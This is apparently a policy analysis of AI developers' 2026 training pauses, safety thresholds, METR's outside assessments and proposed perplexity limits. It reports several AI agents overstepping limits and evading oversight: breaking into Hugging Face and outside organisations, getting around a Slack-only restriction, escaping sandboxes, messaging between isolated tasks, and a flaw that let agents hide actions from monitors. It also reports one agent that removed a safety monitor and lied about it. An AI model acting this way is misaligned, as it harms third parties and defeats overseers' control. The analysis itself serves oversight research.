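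OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave on its own. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, with an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to break in in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected one of the model's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the rejection. These are large improvements, but how reassuring they are depends partly on the number of tests, because even 100 tests without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent. The tests also covered a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

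OpenAI judged all of this evidence itself. In its September announcement, it wrote "we believe" that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, which is the standard in its framework. Outsiders had helped test the safeguards by attacking them, but OpenAI did not describe any outside body that had to agree before it restarted the run or released the model. It left fuller details of the tests for a document to be published at launch, after it had made the decision.

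The new safeguards may slow OpenAI down more than its two-week pause did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model's activity takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity itself. A developer that had a fixed amount of computing power and monitored everything at this rate would lose a sixth of its output, or two months' work every year. OpenAI loses less than that because it doesn't monitor everything, but the loss will continue for as long as the monitoring does.

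The monitoring also works as a small if-then commitment. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The trigger, response and deadline are much clearer than in the Critical rule.

### Stops that no threshold required

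Most of the other stops in 2026 followed an incident or a decision by management.

OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026). In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its instructions were to report its results only in Slack, the company's messaging system. But under the contest's rules, entrants were to post on GitHub, so the model spent about an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted there, according to IT Brief UK. Earlier models had run into the same restrictions and given up. OpenAI used the failures to design new tests and improve the model's training, then restored some access.

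Anthropic also stopped some of its work that summer. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on August 31, it said it had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic acted after its models had already done something wrong.

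OpenAI's second training pause began on September 20, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It then set teams of its strongest models to attack the systems meant to contain them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off live internet access during frontier training, and resumed on October 1.

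As evidence for resuming training, OpenAI said its tests had found no way of getting online that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitoring, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that monitors would notice. OpenAI announced on October 23 that training had restarted about three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security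 overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had cited the first Astra's adherence to its scope as evidence that it was safe to release. Good behaviour in one version was evidently a poor guide to the next, even though the company was watching closely for this problem. OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.2, but on November 18 it still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

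On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining its next flagship model. This is the clearest case of a developer stopping when no threshold or incident required it. Amodei said the delay "was not caused by any safety incidents". Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and safety before it trained the next generation, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters.

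The delay runs from November to January, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by then. Only Anthropic can say whether that condition for restarting has been met. The company announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when the news could disappoint new investors. It also said it would hold back general releases, in addition to its 14-day wait before using new models for capability research.

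### The stops compared

The last column covers outside checks on the decision to end each stop.

| Stop | Trigger | Work halted | Work continued | Length | Who ended it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Judgement | Release | Safety testing | 25 days after the second delay | OpenAI | Experts reviewed the test methods |
| Anthropic's Mythos | Judgement | Release | Work on other models | February to June | Anthropic | None announced |
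| OpenAI's long-running model | Incident | Internal access | Safety work on the model | Not given | OpenAI, in part | None announced |
| OpenAI's summer RL pause | Incident | RL on the latest models meant for deployment | Other research | Two weeks | OpenAI | None announced |
| Astra workloads | Threshold | Work that failed the new controls | Work that met them | From August 7, ending piecemeal | OpenAI | Outside testers, no announced veto |
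| OpenAI's largest RL run | Incident and threshold | That run | Smaller-scale training | Until August 28 | OpenAI | None announced |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Incident | Riskier RL environments and outside cyber tests | Other training | Several weeks for the RL | Anthropic | None announced |
| OpenAI's September pause | Incident | RL and internal use of frontier models | Attacks on its own containment | 11 days | OpenAI | METR and Redwood had not verified fixes |
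| GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgement, after tests | Release | Work on GPT-6.2 | Still held on November 18 | Not ended | None announced |
| Anthropic's next flagship | Judgement | Pretraining | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, still running in early December | Anthropic will decide | None announced |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | A newly trained frontier model | Its use in capability research | Its other uses | 14 days per model | Ends automatically | None announced |

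Only the stop on Astra workloads clearly began because a model might have reached a published capability threshold, though the threshold probably also helped prolong the hold on the largest run. Four stops followed incidents, and four were judgement calls by management. Anthropic committed to its 14-day rule in advance, but the rule applies to every new frontier model, however dangerous it is. The rule is easier to apply than a capability threshold because nobody has to decide whether a test result is bad enough to trigger it.

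The pauses prompted by incidents, where their length is known, were fairly short, perhaps because they had a definite purpose. Engineers could find the weakness, repair it and go back to work. A delay meant to improve a model's alignment has no such clear end, because nobody can say how much improvement is enough. A company might end the delay too early or wait much longer than it expected.

The developer decided when to resume in every stop that has ended, except the one the Commerce Department ordered in June 2026 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

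### What rivals did in the meantime

In August, the technology writer M.G. Siegler compared the mood among AI companies to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He acknowledged that the comparison was flawed because AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*).

Other developers kept releasing models while OpenAI held back its largest training run. Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer on August 10, xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later, and DeepSeek released an experimental model on August 21. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the day OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. During OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, though Google restricted access at first. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI刹车，Meta狂飙*, Meta's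 Muse assistant displaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American chart of free apps less than two weeks after its launch. PYMNTS contrasted the two companies in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026).

By August 10, Anthropic and Meta had both reported models escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

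The releases show that one company's pause did not hold back the supply of new models, including open-weight ones. They are poor evidence that rivals sped up to exploit the pauses, because a model released in August has usually been in preparation for months, and its developer may have planned the date long before OpenAI paused anything.

OpenAI did not visibly lose customers by delaying Astra either. Its share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent in the weeks after it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. The share then fell to the mid-30s, and OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. These figures come from Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal's sources blamed a disappointing launch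 of GPT-6.2. Shelving GPT-6.1 may have made matters worse by leaving GPT-6.2 to meet customers' expectations, but there is no direct evidence of this.

The pauses of 2026 were a fairly mild test of whether a developer would stop while its rivals continued. OpenAI gave up weeks rather than a generation of models, and released a leading product straight after its longest known hold on training. Anthropic is taking a larger risk by delaying pretraining, because that stage gives the next model its basic abilities.

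### Did the pledges work, or did discretion?

Astra is the best evidence that a pledge can change what a company does. OpenAI had named the dangerous ability in advance and tested for it. It announced its suspicion the day after forming it, and imposed stricter controls before it was certain. It then gave a product it was about to sell the most severe rating in its framework. Management could have called the results High and asked for more tests, since the boundary was uncertain and outsiders couldn't see all the evidence. Fortune reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development in response to safety concerns.

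But the framework can't explain most of what the companies did in 2026, when managers who wanted to stop did so without a rule that required it. In February, Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause, but it still postponed pretraining in November. OpenAI suspended training in September because of a configuration error, which is not one of its capability thresholds. Even in August, its staff were slowing research before the company reached its conclusion about Astra.

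The Hugging Face attack exposes a deeper weakness in OpenAI's thresholds, which measured only how capable a model was. OpenAI says Astra took no part in the attack, and the company had rated every earlier model below Critical. The models that broke into Hugging Face were therefore ones whose development OpenAI had not promised to halt. The damage also depended on how securely OpenAI had isolated its models and on whether they would stay within their instructions, so such thresholds can miss the danger from a less capable model in a poorly secured environment.

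The most likely explanation is that the pledge helped prompt OpenAI to respond to Astra. A published threshold gives employees something specific to test for and makes silence riskier for the company if the result later leaks. But the pledge's wording let OpenAI decide how much work to stop and for how long.

Developers who rely on discretion can respond to dangers that nobody wrote down, as happened in September, but this protects the public only while the people in charge remain cautious, so one stop doesn't guarantee another. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards and misled the public, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development ‘Limits’*.

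OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed limits that would leave less to discretion. Developers would agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a "concrete milestone". They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, long before anyone could test the finished model's skill at hacking.

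Perplexity doesn't measure danger directly, and scores are comparable only if every developer tests its models on the same text in the same way. But with a numerical limit, OpenAI could still have argued in August about whether Astra's safeguards were adequate, but not about whether the model had reached the point at which the company had promised to stop.

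## Can outsiders tell whether a threshold was crossed or work has stopped?

A perplexity limit would be easier to check than a judgement about safeguards, but somebody outside the company would still have to see the score. An assessor needs the model itself, or good test results from it, to tell whether it has reached a threshold. Testing the model reveals little about whether the developer then stopped work, so the assessor also needs to know what the company's computers and researchers are doing.

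### Who tests the model, and how hard they try

Developers run most of the tests themselves. Outsiders are usually invited, and test whatever version the developer gives them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got more access than usual from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It could test models that the companies used internally and read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also saw non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. The assessment covered a single month, so it could not show what the companies trained afterwards.

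A test result depends on how much effort the tester puts into drawing out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. The tester may improve the prompt, give the model better tools, train it on similar tasks or let it try many times. A model that succeeds at a task in 10 percent of attempts has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent and the tester can recognise a success. A tester who allows only one attempt may therefore miss a threshold crossing that more attempts would reveal.

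Outsiders can rarely match a developer's effort. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports an estimate from AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford that companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power with their own models as the public does. The estimate is loose, but even with a much smaller gap, an outsider's failure to find a dangerous ability would be weak evidence that the company's own staff could not find it. An outsider's success is stronger evidence that the ability exists, provided the model had not seen the answers in training.

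Whether agents cross a threshold also depends on which tasks the test includes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeed without help at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involve writing code to serve models to users. A test split evenly between the two would give a score of 52 percent, while one with three-quarters coding tasks would give about 39 percent. The same agents would therefore cross a 50 percent threshold on the first test but not on the second.

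Thresholds that rest on judgement are hard to audit even with inside access. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR could make this criticism because it had seen a draft of an internal review and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. Ordinary readers had less to go on because, as METR noted, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

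An auditor can recalculate a figure or confirm that a committee met. It is much harder to prove that a company was wrong to call something "unlikely", especially when honest experts might disagree.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains a number, so it should be one of the easier ones to check. One way to cross it is through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic's definition requires the company to observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve. The new rate must be twice what the company would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

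Doubling means making as much progress in one year as used to take two. Anthropic's example is a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase. A doubled rate would produce two years' worth of that growth in one year, an 81-fold increase. At 1.9 times the normal rate, the increase would be about 65-fold.

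METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks to try to measure how much AI R&D there had really accelerated, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

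The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing this with the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

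Some press reports merged this with a separate finding. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* described the models as improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. METR's factor of two is the total acceleration from all causes. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If both 1.9 and 80 percent are right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

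The study and the threshold overlap, but they do not measure quite the same thing:

| | Anthropic's threshold | METR's study |
|---|---|---|
| What is improving | Overall AI capabilities | Anthropic's models, on well-specified tasks |
| Compared with | The expected rate, and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI | The rate from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Role of AI | Automation plausibly explains a substantial part | AI probably explains most of the current acceleration |
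| Timing | Observed or expected | As of October 2026 |
| Further acceleration | Seems likely | A significant risk |

The comparison period could change the answer. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in METR's earlier period and now rises by 19, which gives METR's ratio of 1.9. If the fastest run of three generations had gained 12 points a year, the ratio for Anthropic's threshold would be about 1.6. But AI already helped with some research before October 2025, and without that help the earlier rate would have been lower and the ratio higher.

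METR's estimate also varies considerably with the method. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR listed other reasons the acceleration might be exaggerated. The index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR also noted that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated real-world effects.

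Productivity surveys would have given a very different number. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Even if they were right about their own work, whole research projects may not have sped up as much, because a project can still wait on experiments, computing power or someone else's decision.

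METR's study makes it plausible that Anthropic had reached its threshold by October, but the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the figure was above 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. In a companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, even though those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic later told securities regulators that it had met the threshold, but it was relying on its expectations about models that did not exist yet, which outsiders can hardly audit.

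### The evidence that the public did not see

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the speedup had exceeded 2. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close the company was to its threshold. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

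METR's study had a similar problem. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

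Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious objection to publishing everything, because publication would increase the danger that METR was investigating, but a much weaker objection to letting a second group of reviewers, or a government, see the evidence in confidence.

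### A common yardstick

Pachocki's proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) would give developers a number to compare, log-perplexity, without anyone having to estimate how much AI has accelerated research. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics had emerged below 0.8, and he expects more between about 0.68 and 0.70. If the logarithms are natural, as is standard in this field, 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7 and 0.69 to about 2.

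These scores are not comparable across developers, partly because each developer's models divide text differently into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two developers' models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 70 for each. If the first model divides the passage into 100 tokens, it scores 0.70. If the second divides it into 125, it scores 0.56. Under a limit of 0.68, the first developer could keep training while the second would have to stop.

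Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this example, but developers would still have to agree on the text. OpenAI's figures come from parts of its own internal code that it kept out of training, and a rival's score on different code would not be comparable. If everyone used a public text, models might meet it in training and do well from memory. An independent body could keep a secret text and test every developer's models on it, but each developer would have to give that body access to its unreleased models.

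Even a comparable score would miss much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity measures the results of pretraining, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model can gain abilities by reasoning at length without predicting text any better. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and from training after pretraining, so a limit on perplexity would not have restrained that progress. A developer could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and keep improving the model through reinforcement learning.

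Pachocki proposes using perplexity alongside other measurements, which would help with this. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, writing in a personal capacity, is unsure perplexity is the right metric but considers it much better than counting computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, and a ceiling on computing power would not account for that.

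The condition for going beyond the limit is less clear. Pachocki says developers would first have to reach a milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, but he has not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

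### Can anyone see that training has stopped?

Outsiders know that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model because Amodei announced it. No such model has appeared, but this is weak evidence that pretraining is on hold, because a leading developer can train several models in a few months without the public noticing. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express's account of METR's November study. At least one of these runs was probably under way on September 12, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. This broke no commitment, since he had not promised to stop training at that point.

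A journalist or rival watching from outside also cannot tell from a data centre's electricity use whether it has stopped pretraining. The data centre can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, run reinforcement learning or test models, so it may draw almost as much power as before. A government with access to the building and its chips could learn more.

Smaller experiments are even harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The smallest data centres that satellites can reliably find hold about a thousand times as many chips.

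A company could continue this kind of research throughout a pause and train a better model afterwards. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that pace, six weeks of research would make training about 14 percent more efficient, even if the company's largest clusters trained nothing during that time. But Scher points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually have to test their ideas with more chips, and those larger experiments are easier to detect.

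A developer could also continue the same work under another name. If it had promised not to train its next flagship model, it might keep training an older one on new data, or describe a large run as a test of its equipment. Some work during a pause is legitimate, such as the smaller training runs that OpenAI used in August to study its models' behaviour. To tell legitimate work from evasion, an inspector would need a list of every job on the company's computers, with the code, the data and the number of chips, and a way to confirm that the list was complete.

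Scher catalogues 28 ways to verify compliance with a ban on AI research under an international agreement, though some are not ready for use. An AI system could screen a company's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, which would keep trade secrets from human inspectors. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the system had seen all the code and that nobody could fool it. Employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. Inspectors could also test the company's models for improvements that its declared work did not explain.

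Whistleblowers could reveal a project that the company had left off its records. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward for AI would require a law or agreement that penalized the hidden work, because the reward is a share of the penalty.

### When the developer itself does not know

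Inspectors who rely on a company's records can learn only what the company has noticed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. If a regulator had asked OpenAI on July 17 whether its models had attacked anyone, the company could have wrongly answered no in good faith. In its August investigation of the incident, METR reported that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages.

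OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Replaying the agents' July activity can test whether the new monitors would have caught that attack, but the engineers who built the monitors already knew what the attack looked like. The next group of agents may use another method or interfere with the monitors. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA.

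Scher expects AI systems to carry out a growing share of AI research, so a company that tells its researchers to stop must also make sure that its AI agents have stopped. These systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, although monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people.

### Outsiders inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with almost the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI promised the same. They could talk to engineers, look through job records and notice an undeclared training run, which makes them better suited than any published report to checking that work has stopped.

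The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a similar arrangement since 1978, with full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. But those inspectors work for the regulator and the plant has to let them in, whereas an embedded evaluator needs the developer's permission.

The developers have not fully delivered the access they promised. In his commentary on Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz writes that both companies have let evaluators in, but without full employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect. METR's acceleration study, which McCandlish says was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme, ran into similar limits. METR received most of the data it requested, but its interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. A few gaps like these can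 be acceptable in an estimate of average progress, but they may undermine an assurance that no forbidden training is taking place, because a single gap could contain the forbidden run.

Reviews of risk reports are better suited to questions about thresholds. Anthropic wants its reviewers to be "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". METR's two reviews in 2026 were certainly candid. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic still gave it deeper access in August. That is some evidence against the worry that critical reviewers won't be invited back. But METR could publish its disagreement without being able to make Anthropic change its conclusion.

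Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures. The review might reveal that the company had skipped a test or failed to consult its board, but a company that followed every step and still reached the wrong conclusion about a threshold could pass. The review is too infrequent to verify a short halt, since a six-week pause can begin and end between reviews.

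| Check | Who pays | Who can publish | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's acceleration study | METR's donors, with free AI use from Anthropic | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | METR's donors, where METR does the work | Depends on the agreement with the developer | Nobody outside the developer |
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | METR's donors, for METR's reviews | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand a review |
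| Yearly review of procedure | Anthropic | Depends on the agreement with Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |

KSL reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models. Taking no payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs developers to grant it access.

Congress could subpoena evidence without Anthropic's permission. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it do so, and thinks members of Congress should see METR's full report. A subpoena could uncover the redacted evidence about how fast Anthropic is progressing. It would be less useful for checking a pause, because the documents might not arrive until the pause was over and would not show a training run that nobody had recorded.

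## What do voluntary pledges gain by being politically cheap?

The case for starting with pledges is that they can be in place years before anything stronger. A company can adopt an if-then commitment as soon as its leadership agrees, and sixteen companies from several countries made the Seoul promise together without any parliament voting on it. A subpoena, by contrast, requires a willing committee in Congress, and a law requires a majority in both chambers.

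### A bargain between people who disagree

Lawmakers rarely restrict an industry unless they believe the danger is close. A company can make a conditional promise without first settling how close it is. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky presented this kind of promise as a compromise. People who think AI will soon be able to advise a weapons maker can expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it never will can expect the company to do little more than run some tests.

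Suppose, for illustration, that a halt would cost a company $10 billion. An executive who sees a 5 percent chance of ever having to halt expects a promise to do so to cost $500 million, while one who sees an 80 percent chance expects it to cost $8 billion. Halting immediately would cost either of them the full $10 billion. The first executive can therefore be willing to sign the promise even if they would refuse to halt now. However, their signature is weak evidence that they would accept the full loss if the promise later required a halt.

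Before a model reaches the threshold, the commitment mainly requires the company to run tests and prepare. Karnofsky thought this preparation was valuable in itself, because a company that expects a dangerous ability in a few years can work out which safeguards it will need by then and hire people to build them. He quoted Anthropic as saying that it had to greatly expand its security and safety teams to have a reasonable chance of preparing its level-3 safeguards in time.

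Pledges also let companies try out tests and safeguards before officials turn them into rules. In 2024, Karnofsky sketched a timetable in which more companies would publish commitments over the next year or two, formal industry standards and outside audits would follow, and policymakers might be able to write regulations as soon as 2026. Companies have published commitments roughly as he hoped, and some state and European laws now build on them. Audits are further behind, since outsiders still mostly need a developer's permission to conduct them.

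The trial period exposed mistakes in Anthropic's first testing schedule and safety margin, and the company was able to drop both after about a year. Had a legislature written them into a statute, removing them would have required another vote, and the mistakes might have stayed in force. The same ease of revision later allowed Anthropic to end its duty to pause.

Karnofsky warned against assuming that if-then commitments would be mature enough to contain extremely dangerous abilities if these arrived within a few years. He also expected any given ability to become cheaper to produce, which would bring in more developers and make it less likely that all of them followed the same practices.

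### Was 2023 too early to stop?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not pause quickly. No pause followed. In September 2023, METR published an alternative under which developers would stop only when a model showed signs of danger.

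Karnofsky has since argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point where Anthropic's original policy called for it. He thinks researchers would have lost opportunities to learn how to make AI safe, and the pause would have done almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive made a similar argument in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the question about a pause had always been what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

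This is a good argument about alignment research, which needs models capable of the behaviour that worries researchers, but a weaker one about government. Officials could have used a pause in 2023 to start registering chips and training inspectors, neither of which required a more capable model. An early pause might also have given governments and companies practice at stopping together.

Stopping would also have been politically easier in 2023. By 2026, much of the American stock market's value depended on hopes for AI. A conditional promise postpones the hardest political decision until the companies that must stop are larger and have more investors and customers to disappoint. Karnofsky and Amodei also work for a company that grew during the years an early pause would have interrupted.

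### Executives ask for a slower pace

In an essay published on September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote that developers had to improve their models more slowly. He used the name of an open letter he linked to, *Pacing the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a group of badly aligned agents could do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

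Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they do. He said it did not mean halting training or technical progress. A developer that paces its work gives up less than one that triggers a stop clause, but pacing starts immediately instead of when a threshold is reached.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for anyone else. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei also wanted governments to make other companies match the first step, but he didn't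 want to wait for legislation. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that passing laws can take time and AI is advancing quickly, so companies should work together on voluntary standards in the meantime.

Other executives replied within days. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

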